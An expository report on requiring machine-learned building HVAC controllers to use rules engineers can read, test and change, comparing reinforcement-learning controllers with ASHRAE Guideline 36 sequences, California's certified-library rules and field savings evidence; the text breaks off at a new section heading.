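# Requiring learned controllers to use rules that engineers can read: evidence from building control

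## How buildings are controlled and what makes a policy auditable

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment keeps a building at a comfortable temperature and supplies fresh air. It accounts for more than 40% of an average building's energy use, according to *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management* (Nagy, Henze and colleagues, 2023). In a large building, a building automation system (BAS), a network of controllers, sensors and operator screens, runs the equipment by rules that engineers have written. Researchers have also trained controllers by machine learning, and some of these have saved energy in simulation and in a few real buildings. Most of these learned controllers are neural networks, so an engineer can see their commands but cannot trace them to a rule.

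A building owner can install such a controller as it is, or require a learned controller whose logic the people running the plant can read, test and change. Whether to require this depends on what those people do with control logic today.

### One afternoon in a five-zone office

In *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis*, Razzano, Brandi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small office in Turin during July. The office has 511 square metres of floor and is divided into five zones, one on each side and one in the core. A single air handling unit (AHU) mixes outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, cools the mixture and blows it through ducts to all five zones. A damper in each zone's variable air volume (VAV) box sets how much of that air the zone receives. The plant starts at 06:00, two hours before the first occupants arrive, and the target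 temperature in every zone is 24 °C.

Suppose it is 3 p.m., the temperature outside is 30 °C, and the sun has reached the west windows. The temperature sensor in the west zone reads 24.8 °C, so the controller on that zone's VAV box opens the damper and more cool air flows in. The wider opening lowers the pressure in the supply duct. A pressure sensor detects the drop, and the fan speeds up until the pressure is back at its target. More air now crosses the cooling coil, a heat exchanger carrying chilled water, and leaves it slightly warmer than before. A sensor downstream detects the rise in temperature, and the coil valve opens to admit more water.

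Upstream of the coil, a set of dampers called the economizer fixes the mix of outdoor and returning air. If a fraction $x$ of the air comes from outdoors, the mixture has the temperature

$$T_{mix} = x\,T_{out} + (1-x)\,T_{ret}$$

With return air at 25 °C and $x = 0.2$, the mixture is at 26 °C. More outdoor air would add to the coil's load, so on this afternoon the dampers stay at the minimum that ventilation requires. On a cool morning the same dampers would open wide, because outdoor air would do some of the cooling in place of the coil.

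Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, sort the feedback loops of such a plant into four families, for zone temperature, duct pressure, supply air temperature and mixed air. Most loops are proportional-integral, which means the command to the valve or damper depends on both the present gap between measurement and target and the gap accumulated so far. Using the present gap alone would leave the room permanently a little off target.

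Every loop needs a setpoint, the target value it holds, which has to be chosen separately. In this office, a person or a program has to choose setpoints for the zone temperature, duct pressure, supply air temperature and chilled water temperature. These choices involve trade-offs, since colder supply air lets the fan move less air but makes the chiller work harder. The base case in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Example Application* is an older standard sequence that holds the supply air at 12 °C for cooling throughout occupied hours. Guideline 36, a newer set of standard sequences from the engineering society ASHRAE, adjusts that setpoint based on the weather and requests from the zones.

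A supervisory controller chooses setpoints, and local feedback loops adjust the valves, dampers and fans to meet them. A direct controller commands those devices itself. A bad setpoint makes the plant hold a wasteful or uncomfortable target, but the loops still work, whereas no loop corrects a bad direct command. Nagy and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are better suited to high-level energy management than to local feedback control. Some designs combine supervisory and direct control. The learned controller in the Turin study chose the chilled-water temperature setpoint and also positioned the coil valve and economizer dampers directly, while a conventional sequence controlled the fan and VAV boxes.

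### Who handles the control logic

An HVAC system's sequence of operation is its written control logic, which states what each device does under each condition. Four parties handle it in turn.

The design engineer selects a control sequence and writes it into the project specifications, as the trade magazine Engineered Systems describes. This engineer must be able to state what the plant should do and adapt a standard sequence to the building. The controls contractor then bids on the specification, and one of the contractor's technicians translates the prose into the programming language of the installed product. The text must have one meaning for this to work, but Wetter, Ehrlich and colleagues (2022) report in *OpenBuildingControl* that it often has several, and that some contractors, instead of translating the text, reuse a sequence from a similar job that appears to have the same intent.

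Commissioning is the documented process of testing that an installed system does what its design says. ASHRAE's *HVAC Commissioning* advises that the commissioning agent who leads it be independent of the designer and the contractor. The basic tool is the functional test, in which the agent forces a condition and compares the system's response with the written control sequence. For a VAV box, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Use Cases* has the agent switch the box between unoccupied and occupied modes, force the airflow setpoint to zero and then to its minimum, and drive the damper fully open and fully closed. The sequence must be specific enough that a system can fail to follow it. The trade paper ACHR News points out that a commissioning professional cannot write meaningful tests for a vague one.

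Finally, the operator takes over the building and usually stays involved for far longer than the other three. When the west zone is too warm at three o'clock, the operator has to find out why and change something without disrupting the other four zones.

Written rules do not guarantee correct control. Wetter and colleagues cite research in which programming errors were the leading cause of control problems in large commercial buildings with custom-built HVAC systems. They also cite a study of 481 operational issues in existing buildings, in which correcting control problems accounted for more than 75% of the energy savings available from commissioning. The commissioning agent and the operator find such errors by comparing the plant's behavior with the written rules.

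### Policies, rewards and trained networks

A policy is any rule that maps what a controller observes to what it commands. Thermostats and sequences of operation both embody policies. Nagy and colleagues write conventional rule-based control as $u = \pi(m)$, where $m$ is the measurements and $u$ is the commands, and learned control as $a = \pi(s)$. Mathematically, these are the same kind of object, but an engineer writes the first and a training procedure produces the second.

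In reinforcement learning (RL), that procedure is trial and error. A program called the agent issues commands, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Formally it maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that arrive later.

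In the Turin office the agent received 25 numbers every half hour, among them the five zone temperatures, the five damper positions, the hour, and the outdoor temperature for each of the next four hours. Its reward was

$$R = -(E + Z + S)$$

Here $E$ is the electricity used by the fan and chiller, $Z$ is a penalty for zones more than 1 °C from the setpoint, and $S$ is a penalty for supply air outside 12 to 18 °C. The penalty is larger for overheating than for overcooling, because $Z$ grows with the square of the deviation on the warm side but only in proportion to it on the cold side, so a zone at 26 °C gets a penalty of 4 points and a zone at 22 °C gets 2. Training covered 20 simulated Julys and took about three hours.

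Any engineer can read and question that reward, but it describes only what training aimed for. The policy can fall short of that aim in some conditions, and the formula doesn't show which ones. The policy was a neural network that turned 25 inputs into three commands through two hidden layers of 64 neurons. It had nearly 6,000 weights, none of which corresponds on its own to a condition or a device.

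This leaves the four parties with little to work with. The design engineer can specify the logic only by naming a file. The contractor can load the file but has nothing to interpret. The commissioning agent can test outcomes, such as whether every zone stays between 23 and 25 °C, but cannot check a given command against a written response. An operator handling a complaint from the west zone can see the valve position but not the reason for it, and changing a weight would also change commands in conditions unrelated to the complaint. A policy whose commands people can observe but not trace to readable rules is called a black-box policy.

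### Four abilities

An auditable policy is one with which a competent engineer, without the developer's help, can do four things:

- predict the command for a given set of observations;
- trace a command to the rule that produced it;
- write a pass-or-fail test for that rule;
- change the rule knowing what else changes.

The condition about the developer matters because the developer may be gone, or out of business, by the time the operator needs an answer.

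Razzano and colleagues went on to produce a policy that comes close to meeting this definition. They used distillation, which means training a simple policy to imitate a complex one, and obtained seven rules for the chilled-water setpoint:

| Rule | Supply air | Further conditions | Water setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 13 °C | core-zone damper more than 68% open | 11.0 °C |
| 2 | below 13 °C | core-zone damper at most 68% open; under 19 °C outdoors in 2 hours | 11.5 °C |
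| 3 | below 13 °C | core-zone damper at most 68% open; 19 °C or more in 2 hours; over 23 °C in 4 hours | 12.5 °C |
| 4 | below 13 °C | core-zone damper at most 68% open; 19 °C or more in 2 hours; 23 °C or less in 4 hours | 11.0 °C |
| 5 | 13 °C or above | east zone over 24 °C | 12.0 °C |
| 6 | 13 °C to below 14.5 °C | east zone at 24 °C or less | 13.0 °C |
| 7 | 14.5 °C or above | east zone at 24 °C or less | 14.0 °C |

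Suppose the supply air is at 12.6 °C, the core damper is 55% open, and the forecast is 30 °C in two hours and 27 °C in four. Rule 3 applies and sets the setpoint to 12.5 °C, so a reader can predict the setpoint and trace it to a rule in a few seconds. To test rule 1, the commissioning agent keeps the supply air below 13 °C, drives the core damper to 75% and checks that the setpoint is 11 °C. Any other value is a failure. An operator who raises the damper threshold from 68% to 75% knows that commands can change only when the supply air is below 13 °C and the damper is between those two positions.

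In the table, a hotter forecast leads to warmer water between rules 3 and 4, whereas the conventional sequences in the same study lower the water temperature as the weather gets hotter. There may be a good reason for the learned rule, but an engineer would want to ask about it, and would have had trouble noticing the pattern in 6,000 weights.

The table still has limits, because six more rules set the economizer dampers and nine set the coil valve at the same time. Colder water also changes the supply air temperature, on which all seven rules depend. An engineer can predict each command exactly but the building's response only roughly. The same is true of any ordinary sequence of operation, so the definition concerns commands.

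A policy can be too large to audit even when each of its rules is readable. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, built a decision tree with 1,646 leaves, each a setpoint command, and called it "fully interpretable" because every branching compares one measurement with one threshold. An engineer could trace a single command through the tree, though the longest path has at least eleven comparisons. But nobody could keep the whole tree in mind well enough to predict its commands or tell which leaves would be affected by changing a threshold near the root.

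Researchers have not settled where, between seven rules and 1,646 leaves, a policy becomes too large to audit. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, hold that a policy must be compact enough to read and simulate, and they use the number of leaves as a proxy. They also concede that a larger tree built on familiar quantities may be easier to follow than a smaller one. A better measure is how well people can predict what a policy will do. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a study in which 30 participants worked out what a decision tree would do in the game Ms. Pac-Man, while the researchers recorded their accuracy and response time. The participants had training in RL, so their scores are a poor guide to how building operators would do. The same test would work with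 HVAC technicians and a control sequence, though it would measure only the first of the four abilities.

### Readable, checkable and explained

A developer may offer to keep the network and attach an explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes policies whose form makes them understandable from surrogate models, which imitate an opaque policy to explain it. A surrogate that replaces the network in the plant is itself a policy, so the four abilities apply to it directly. They do not apply in the same way when the network keeps control and the surrogate only explains its actions.

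Such commentary can help with simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well a person can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. Tests with people are hard to run at scale, so recent work often uses a language model instead. Those results are weak evidence of how well an operator could predict the outputs, especially because, as the paper argues, the language model can bypass the explanation.

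A surrogate supports the other three abilities less well. Tracing a command leads to a rule in the surrogate, but the network issued the command. How often that rule misleads the operator depends on fidelity, the share of situations in which the surrogate and the network give the same command. At a hypothetical fidelity of 95%, a controller that decides every half hour from 06:00 to 19:00 would depart from its explanation about once a day, and the operator would not know when. A functional test written from the surrogate can fail even when the network is behaving as trained. Editing the surrogate does not change how the network controls the building.

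The large tree isn't readable, but it can be formally checked, because a computer program can test whether each of its 1,646 leaves satisfies a stated requirement. Control sequences written in ordinary English are readable, but Wetter and colleagues observe that nobody can formally test them for correctness and that their ambiguity allows implementations the designer never intended. When specialists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory programmed Guideline 36, they discovered various errors and misreadings only after simulating the controls together with the building. An auditable policy has to be readable and exact enough for two engineers to derive the same test from it. A deployer may also want proof by computer as a safeguard.

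These requirements narrow the policy family, the set of forms a policy may take (all decision trees with at most ten leaves, for example). The best policy in a narrow family can never score higher than the best policy of any form, but training seldom finds the best policy of any form, so the actual loss varies. When Ringer and Tokic converted networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the tree for a simulated running robot scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, while in a lunar-landing task the tree scored 233 against the network's 149. In a building, the loss may mean higher electricity use or less comfortable rooms. A deployer has to decide in which buildings that loss is worth accepting so that engineers and operators can catch faults in a set of rules that they would miss in a network.

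## Start from a standard sequence: how Guideline 36 works and what it saves

An owner deciding between a learned controller and readable rules should compare the controller with a good set of such rules. For the air systems of large buildings, the obvious candidate is Guideline 36, *High-Performance Sequences of Operation for HVAC Systems*, which ASHRAE first published in 2018.

### Why ASHRAE wrote standard sequences

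Zhou's *The State of ASHRAE Guideline 36* describes an industry in which each manufacturer of building automation systems supplies its own control logic, tied to its own programming software. Mechanical engineers often lack access to that software and cannot interpret the logic without the manufacturer's training, so their specifications tend to be vague. Contractors fill the gaps with sequences from earlier jobs or the manufacturer's templates. Deadlines discourage careful tuning. Small and medium-sized projects often have no engineer overseeing the controls and no independent commissioning agent, and the quality then depends largely on the contractor.

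Guideline 36 specifies the control logic in enough detail that a manufacturer can program it once and contractors can reuse the program. This narrows the gap between the written sequence and the installed program. Johnson Controls, Siemens, Trane and several competitors now supply libraries that implement all or part of the guideline.

The guideline covers AHUs, VAV boxes and central plants. It defines operating modes, such as warmup before people arrive and setback overnight, and specifies minimum airflows, setpoint resets and rules for detecting faults. ASHRAE released the air-side sequences first, and they remain the most widely adopted. Its committee is still working on heat pumps, laboratories, data centers and cold climates.

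All this detail makes the guideline harder to use. Contractors have more to learn than on a conventional job, and Zhou describes a consultant in Minnesota who specified simpler sequences he already knew, citing the guideline's complexity. Many engineers and owners have heard of Guideline 36 but never applied it, largely because it is voluntary in most places.

### Trim-and-respond, step by step

In the five-zone office, a conventional sequence would keep the duct pressure setpoint fixed, at a value high enough for the hottest day. On milder days the zones need less air, so the VAV dampers close partway and the fan pushes against them. The power a fan draws is roughly

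$$P = \frac{Q\,\Delta p}{\eta}$$

where $Q$ is the airflow, $\Delta p$ is the pressure rise across the fan and $\eta$ is the combined efficiency of the fan and its motor. If a lower pressure can deliver the same airflow through wider dampers, the fan uses less electricity.

Trim-and-respond logic searches for this lower pressure by reducing the setpoint a little at a time until enough zones run short of air, then raising it again. A VAV box signals a shortage by sending requests. It sends one when its damper is more than 95% open, because a damper that far open can admit little more air unless the duct pressure rises. It sends two if its airflow is also below 70% of the airflow setpoint, and three if the airflow is below 50%.

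Nine parameters govern the response. The values below are close to the guideline's defaults, except for the maximum. Technicians determine the maximum for each duct system, and this example uses 300 Pa.

| Parameter | What it does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start setpoint | applies when the fan starts | 120 Pa |
| Minimum setpoint | stops the setpoint from falling further | 25 Pa |
| Maximum setpoint | stops the setpoint from rising further | 300 Pa |
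| Delay | holds the start setpoint after the fan starts | 10 minutes |
| Time step | separates one adjustment from the next | 2 minutes |
| Ignored requests | lets a few zones go short without a response | 2 |
| Trim amount | changes the setpoint at every time step | −12 Pa |
| Response per request | applies to each request beyond the ignored ones | +15 Pa |
| Response cap | limits the total response in one time step | +32 Pa |

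Let $R$ be the number of requests and $I$ the number of ignored requests. When $R$ is no greater than $I$, the setpoint $p$ changes by the trim amount alone. When $R$ is greater than $I$, the controller adds a response:

$$p_{new} = p_{old} + p_{trim} + \min\big(p_{res}\,(R - I),\; p_{cap}\big)$$

It then keeps the answer between the minimum and the maximum.

Suppose that by 3 p.m. on the July afternoon the setpoint has come down to 96 Pa. The next three time steps might go like this:

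| Time | Requests | Change | New setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | 1 | −12 Pa | 84 Pa |
| 15:02 | 3 | −12 + 15 = +3 Pa | 87 Pa |
| 15:04 | 5 | −12 + 32 = +20 Pa | 107 Pa |

At 15:00 only the west zone's damper is wide open, so the controller receives one request. It ignores up to two, so it trims the pressure setpoint. The lower pressure leaves the west box with less than 70% of the air it needs, and at 15:02 that box sends two requests. The south box, whose damper has now passed 95%, sends one. The total is now one more than the controller ignores, so it raises the setpoint slightly. By 15:04 the south box is also below 70% of the airflow it needs, and a meeting has filled the core zone. The west and south boxes send two requests each and the core box sends one. The three requests beyond the two ignored would add 45 Pa, but a cap limits the increase to 32 Pa.

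With these values the setpoint falls slowly and can rise faster. If no zone sends a request, it falls from 120 Pa to the minimum in eight time steps, or 16 minutes. The response per request has to be larger than the trim amount. At 10 Pa per request, the setpoint would have kept falling at 15:02 despite the third request.

A zone with an undersized duct or a stuck damper can send requests all day and keep the pressure high for the whole building. Ignoring two requests gives some protection. The guideline also includes an importance multiplier, which lets an operator reduce the weight of one zone's requests. A request-hours accumulator totals each zone's requests over time, so the operator can find zones that send too many.

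Trim-and-respond easily meets the definition of an auditable policy. An engineer who knows the current setpoint and the number of requests can work out the next setpoint by hand, and can trace any rise to the boxes that sent the requests. For a functional test, the commissioning agent can drive three dampers fully open while their boxes still receive adequate air, keep the other boxes satisfied, and check that the setpoint climbs by 3 Pa every two minutes. The effect of changing a parameter is just as easy to follow. Raising the number of ignored requests from two to three alters the command only when there are three, four or five requests, because with six or more the cap applies either way.

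The engineer does need to know the present setpoint, because trim-and-respond has memory. The same conditions in a building can produce different commands if the pressure was different beforehand. The seven distilled rules for the Turin office have no such memory, which makes them easier to predict in that respect than the industry standard.

### Supply air temperature and the economizer

For supply air temperature, relaxing the setpoint means letting the air get warmer. Guideline 36 combines a rule based on outdoor temperature with trim-and-respond. With typical settings, the setpoint stays at its minimum of 12 °C when the outdoor temperature is 21 °C or more. It rises linearly as the outdoor temperature falls, and reaches an upper limit when it is 16 °C outdoors. Trim-and-respond moves that upper limit between 12 and 18 °C, raising it by about 0.1 °C at each time step and lowering it when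 enough zones need more cooling. For example, if it is 18.5 °C outdoors and the upper limit is 16 °C, the setpoint is 14 °C, halfway between the minimum and the upper limit.

On the 30 °C afternoon in Turin, this logic would set the supply air to 12 °C no matter how few zones sent requests. The older standard sequence holds that same temperature all day. The reset saves energy in milder weather, when warmer supply air reduces the load on the cooling coil and means some zones do not have to reheat air the plant has just chilled.

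Under the economizer sequence, a controller whose supply air is too warm first opens the outdoor air dampers, and it opens the coil valve only if the dampers cannot provide enough cooling. With return air at 23 °C, outdoor air at 8 °C and a setpoint of 13 °C, the mixing equation gives

$$x = \frac{23 - 13}{23 - 8} \approx 0.67$$

so a mixture with two-thirds outdoor air meets the setpoint with the valve shut, leaving aside the small amount of heat from the fan. Once the outdoor air passes a high limit, which depends on the type of sensor and the climate zone, the dampers go back to the minimum for ventilation.

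### What the sequences save

The best field evidence comes from *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*, a 2026 study by Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It reports measurements from 17 projects in which contractors changed only the programming of existing systems. HVAC energy use fell by 2% to 49%, with a median of 18%. Fourteen of the buildings were offices or mixed-use buildings with offices. The study covered the three AHU sequences described above but not the guideline's logic for VAV boxes, so 18% is an estimate for only part of Guideline 36. Fifteen projects used the pressure reset, twelve used the temperature reset and only three used the economizer sequence.

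The research team took these savings figures from the companies that did the work and did not assess them independently. Companies with disappointing results had less reason to share them. Most of the data come from California, where the weather is milder than in much of the United States. Many sites had no separate meters for fans, cooling and heating. For nine of them, the team had only total HVAC electricity and gas, so it divided the electricity using typical shares from a national survey. It also assumed that boilers were 80% efficient, although field studies have found annual efficiencies as low as 33% to 50%.

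Oddly, the projects that reset only duct pressure had a higher median saving (25%) than those that reset both pressure and supply air temperature (19%). Deshpande and colleagues point out that buildings start from different conditions, and that the pressure-only results come from an earlier study of five Iowa Army National Guard buildings. That study used a modified trim-and-respond, which made larger adjustments when dampers were further from their target.

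The calculation for those five sites used only fan energy, which may matter more. If their percentages are shares of fan energy, they are not comparable with the others, which are shares of all HVAC energy. For example, if fans used a third of a building's HVAC energy, a 25% cut in fan energy would reduce total HVAC energy by about 8%. Converting the five figures to shares of all HVAC energy would then probably bring the median for all 17 projects below 18%.

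Savings were larger in studies of more complete installations. Zhou cites a 2022 simulation study by Zhang and colleagues in which applying Guideline 36 to existing VAV systems in a medium-sized commercial building reduced HVAC energy use by 31% on average. That figure is closer to what the sequences could save than to what an owner should expect, because a simulated controller runs exactly as written and the simulated equipment has only the faults the modeler includes.

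Zhou also reports on California demonstrations by Cheng, Singla and Paliaga, published in 2022. Projects that changed only software cut whole-building electricity use by 11% to 24% and paid for themselves in two to eight years. Projects that also replaced hardware cut it by 15% to 35%, with a payback of six to eight years. Whole-building electricity includes lighting and office equipment, so the same HVAC saving is a smaller percentage of it. If HVAC used 40% of a building's electricity, an 11% cut for the building would be a cut of about 28% for the HVAC system. The highest HVAC saving in these demonstrations was 58%.

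Central plants have their own sequences, but there is less evidence of how much these save. In field tests that Zhou describes, an open-source version of the guideline's plant logic saved 4% to 10% at hot water plants and 19% at one chilled water plant.

Zhou credits the California results to engineering oversight, experienced contractors and thorough commissioning. These were missing at a small Minnesota library, where the contractor never enabled several operating modes and electricity use rose by 2.8%. An owner with good support can reasonably plan on an HVAC saving in the teens from reprogramming an older system, though the actual figure could be much higher or lower. That saving requires no machine learning, so a learned controller should be credited only with any further savings.

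### California writes the sequences into law

California's 2025 Energy Code, which has applied to new permit applications since January 1, 2026, makes Guideline 36 part of a legal route to a building permit. The code is an example of a government specifying the policy family for a controller, although it does not mention readability as a goal.

The code sets mandatory requirements for all buildings, then lets the builder choose between two paths. The prescriptive path requires each component to meet its own requirement, while the performance path requires the building as a whole to stay within an energy budget. The California Building Standards Commission's *2025 California Energy Code Part 6 Errata* (2026) lists Section 140.4, which contains the Guideline 36 rules, in the prescriptive column of its table of applicable sections. A project can therefore avoid those rules by taking the performance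 path.

According to Energy Code Ace's *What's Changed in 2025?*, a fact sheet from a training program that California's utilities fund, digital controls on the prescriptive path must now follow Guideline 36 for resetting duct static pressure, controlling zones with reheat, operating economizers and resetting supply air temperature. Section 140.4(r) adds that any controller a technician can program in the field must use logic from a programming library that the manufacturer has certified to the state. The requirement applies to every part of the equipment's control that the library covers, so a contractor cannot use the library for the pressure reset and write custom logic for the other parts.

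Simple zone controllers that a technician can configure but not program must follow the sequences, but they don't have to take their logic from a certified library. The Guideline 36 rules also apply only to new or replacement equipment, not to alterations of existing equipment, so they don't seem to cover an owner who adds a learned supervisory controller to an old air handler.

### What a certified library must contain

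Joint Appendix 18 (JA18), in the California Energy Commission's *2025 Reference Appendices for the 2025 Building Energy Efficiency Standards* (2025), lists the logic that a certified library must contain. The list includes:

- trim-and-respond, with its importance multipliers and request-hours accumulator;
- ventilation, temperature control and operating modes for zones;
- VAV boxes with and without reheat;
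- AHUs that serve several zones, including fan speed, supply air temperature, economizer limits, outdoor air, alarms and fault detection.

The list requires the air handler to send requests to the central plant but does not include the plant's own sequences. If the Turin office were a new building in California, the prescriptive path would cover two of the three things its learned controller commanded, the coil valve and the economizer dampers, but not the chilled water setpoint.

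To certify a library, a company must submit a list of the control points it uses, a test plan with the inputs and outputs of each test, and documentation of the program, such as screenshots or a script. A company officer then declares under penalty of perjury that the information is true and complete. Certification thus relies on the company's own tests, and manufacturers do not yet share a standard method for these, though an ASHRAE committee formed in 2025 is writing one.

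The appendix names sections of logic but gives no numbers for the trim amount or the response per request. The policy family it prescribes therefore consists of every controller with the guideline's structure, whatever its settings. On a plain reading, a learning program that only tuned those settings could work within certified logic. The California Energy Commission's *Blueprint Newsletter* (2025), which answers common questions about certification, does not discuss that possibility.

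Requiring controllers to use this family is much stricter than requiring them to be auditable. The rules that Razzano and colleagues distilled for the Turin coil valve and economizer would fail the stricter requirement, as would the original neural network, because neither comes from a certified library. The requirement gives California uniformity, and an inspector can check for a certificate without judging the logic. But it also excludes any readable policy that is better than the guideline. The code refers to the 2021 edition of Guideline 36, although ASHRAE has since published a 2024 edition, so even improvements to the guideline don't count until the state adopts them.

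If a manufacturer fixes a bug in a certified library, the state's Energy Commission reviews the part of the logic that changed. The original certification remains valid after any update that doesn't affect the JA18 requirements, and a bug fix of that kind needs only a written description and a new declaration. This process suits software that changes rarely, but it would work poorly for a neural network that the developer retrained every month, because no one could identify which part of the logic had changed.

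### Locked logic

JA18 does not require anyone to lock the certified program, but manufacturers have chosen to do so. Automated Logic, a controls company owned by Carrier, announced in December 2025 that its certified logic would lock when a technician downloads it to the controller, while logic outside the certified section would stay editable. Carrier's *California Title 24 JA18 Compliance* describes the same arrangement, with a digital signature on the certified part. These two companies had an early lead. The trade article *Two JA18-Certified Control Libraries Now on the CEC List* reported in spring 2026 that Carrier owned both libraries then on the state's list.

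A lock prevents the improvised edits that Guideline 36 was meant to end. It also means operators can no longer change the rule itself, which removes part of the fourth ability in the definition of an auditable policy. They can presumably still adjust parameters such as the trim amount, because the resets need tuning in every building, but Automated Logic does not address this in its announcement.

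Certification also does not guarantee that the building's engineer can read the program, because a manufacturer can apply to the Energy Commission to keep its code confidential. The engineer would then read the published guideline and rely on the manufacturer's declaration that the locked program matches it. This is still far better than having only a network's weights, because the engineer can use the guideline to predict a command and write a test for it. But if the test fails, the engineer may have to ask the manufacturer why, which the definition of an auditable policy was meant to avoid.

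### Room for a learned controller

According to the California Energy Commission's newsletter, a project may still use a noncertified library if it complies through the performance path. The Commission's *2025 Building Energy Efficiency Standards for Residential and Nonresidential Buildings* says this path gives builders "complete freedom in their designs" as long as the building is as efficient overall as one that follows the prescriptive path.

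Efficiency here means a result from a computer model. The *2025 Nonresidential Compliance Manual* (Bucaneg, 2025) explains that a state-approved program simulates the proposed building, calculates its energy budget and determines whether the design complies. The budget comes from a standard version of the same building that meets the mandatory and prescriptive requirements. A design in which a neural network controls the air handler would have to perform at least as well in the simulation as that standard version.

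The approved program would still need some way to represent the network, and the Commission's answer about noncertified libraries does not explain how it would do so. If the program counted none of the learned controller's savings, or rated it worse than Guideline 36, the designer could still make up the difference elsewhere, such as with better shading. The building would then be legal, but its permit would not be evidence that the controller saved energy.

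The mandatory requirements still apply on the performance path. The official table lists ventilation, required controls, commissioning and acceptance testing among them. A learned controller in a new California office may use any logic, but it still has to supply the required outdoor air, and the building's systems have to pass the state's acceptance tests before people move in.

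## Measure what learning adds over the standard sequence

An owner who turns down a neural network can still install Guideline 36, so the most this refusal can cost is the difference in energy use between the two. Let $E_G$ be the HVAC energy a building uses under a well-tuned standard sequence, and $E_L$ the energy it uses under the best learned controller of any form. The gain from learning is

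$$g = 1 - \frac{E_L}{E_G}$$

Suppose HVAC costs €40,000 a year under the standard sequence and $g$ is 10%. Requiring readable rules then costs the owner at most €4,000 a year, and less if someone finds readable rules that do better than Guideline 36.

Many published savings do not give $g$ directly, because they compare the learned controller with an older, less efficient one. If Guideline 36 saves a fraction $s_G$ against that older controller and the learned controller saves $s_L$, then

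$$g = 1 - \frac{1 - s_L}{1 - s_G}$$

Savings of 30% and 37%, for example, give a $g$ of 10%.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both controllers have to run the same equipment. This is easy in simulation, but a real air handler can run under only one controller at a time. Researchers can alternate the two, perhaps weekly, and correct for the weather. They can also give the learned controller a few rooms and leave the rest of the building unchanged, but then heat passing through the interior walls distorts the result. If the test rooms drift down to 19 °C in winter while their neighbors stay at 21 °C, the neighbors' equipment supplies part of the test rooms' heat, so some of the energy that the test rooms appear to save is used next door instead. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) and *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings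 Estimates When Controlling Only Part* (2026) both warn about such trials.

The rooms also have to be equally comfortable under both controllers, since any controller can save energy by letting them get too warm. A developer can treat comfort as a constraint, which forbids temperatures outside a band, or as a cost, which lets the controller trade some discomfort for lower energy use. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about this choice. The reward in the Turin office treats comfort as a cost. Two controllers trained or tuned that way will rarely keep rooms equally comfortable, so their energy figures mean little without the discomfort figures. The limits should cover air quality as well as temperature, and some should apply at night, because pipes can freeze in an empty building.

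The baseline needs tuning too, because developers adjust a learned controller many times before they publish its results, while a Guideline 36 controller on default settings has not been tuned. Its performance may also depend on how a contractor deploys it. Huang, Yoon and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Unveiling the Role of Deployment in the Performance of ASHRAE Guideline 36* by simulating six cases for one building.

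Finally, the test should use weather and occupancy that the developer did not use for training or tuning. *Smart building HVAC control challenge* (2026) describes a competition in which the winning controllers cut thermal energy costs by 36% to 76% relative to a baseline. But Shieh and Fu (2026) point out in *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* that participants could tune their controllers by rerunning the scored scenarios. Operators of a real building cannot rerun a past period to tune its controller.

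Headline figures are hard to use for this reason. In their 2026 review, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues chart savings from simulations and field trials side by side but caution that the values are not directly comparable. They cite energy-cost reductions of up to 45% with deep Q-learning, a type of RL, and up to 10.8% a month from scheduling ice storage. An owner cannot turn either number into $g$ without knowing what Guideline 36 would have saved in the same building.

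### The Oak Ridge field tests

The most direct field evidence comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Yoon, Amasyali and colleagues (2024), in *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control*, ran three tests at the laboratory's commercial building test facility, with conventional control, Guideline 36 control and RL. Average hourly HVAC energy use was 45% lower under Guideline 36 than under conventional control, and 66% lower under RL. These figures give

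$$g = 1 - \frac{0.34}{0.55} \approx 38\%$$

The team then used a calibrated model of the building to estimate savings over a whole year, and got 42% for Guideline 36 and 54% for RL. By that estimate, RL uses 21% less energy than Guideline 36, a little over half the difference measured in the field. The annual figure is the better guide because the field tests had to take place at different times, and so in different weather, whereas the model can run each controller through the same year. Guideline 36 still achieved more than three-quarters of RL's annual saving without any learning.

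The field figures are stronger evidence if the tests ran for a long time, but the paper's abstract gives hourly averages without a duration. *Implementation of ASHRAE Guideline 36 Control Logic into Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (Yoon, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes five initial runs of Guideline 36 at the laboratory between March 15 and April 1, 2022. The shortest lasted seven hours and the longest just under three days. The weather was so warm that the team had to raise the heating setpoint, at one point to 26.7 °C, to make the VAV boxes heat at all. If the later comparison used runs of similar length, the 45% and 66% figures each come from only a few days of data.

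The two-story research building used in 2022 had ten office zones and no occupants. Lights, humidifiers and heaters were used to simulate people and their equipment. This makes conditions easier to repeat, but it also means nobody is there to open windows, change thermostats or complain.

The 21% also depends on how much of Guideline 36 the team implemented. The 2024 comparison used trim-and-respond and the VAV box logic. In the 2022 implementation, trim-and-respond reset only the supply air temperature, and the program sent no commands for duct pressure or the economizer. If the comparison used the same program, RL was compared with an incomplete Guideline 36. Contractors used the pressure reset more often than any other part in the field projects that Deshpande and colleagues collected, and adding it would probably have reduced the 21%.

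### Setpoints or valves

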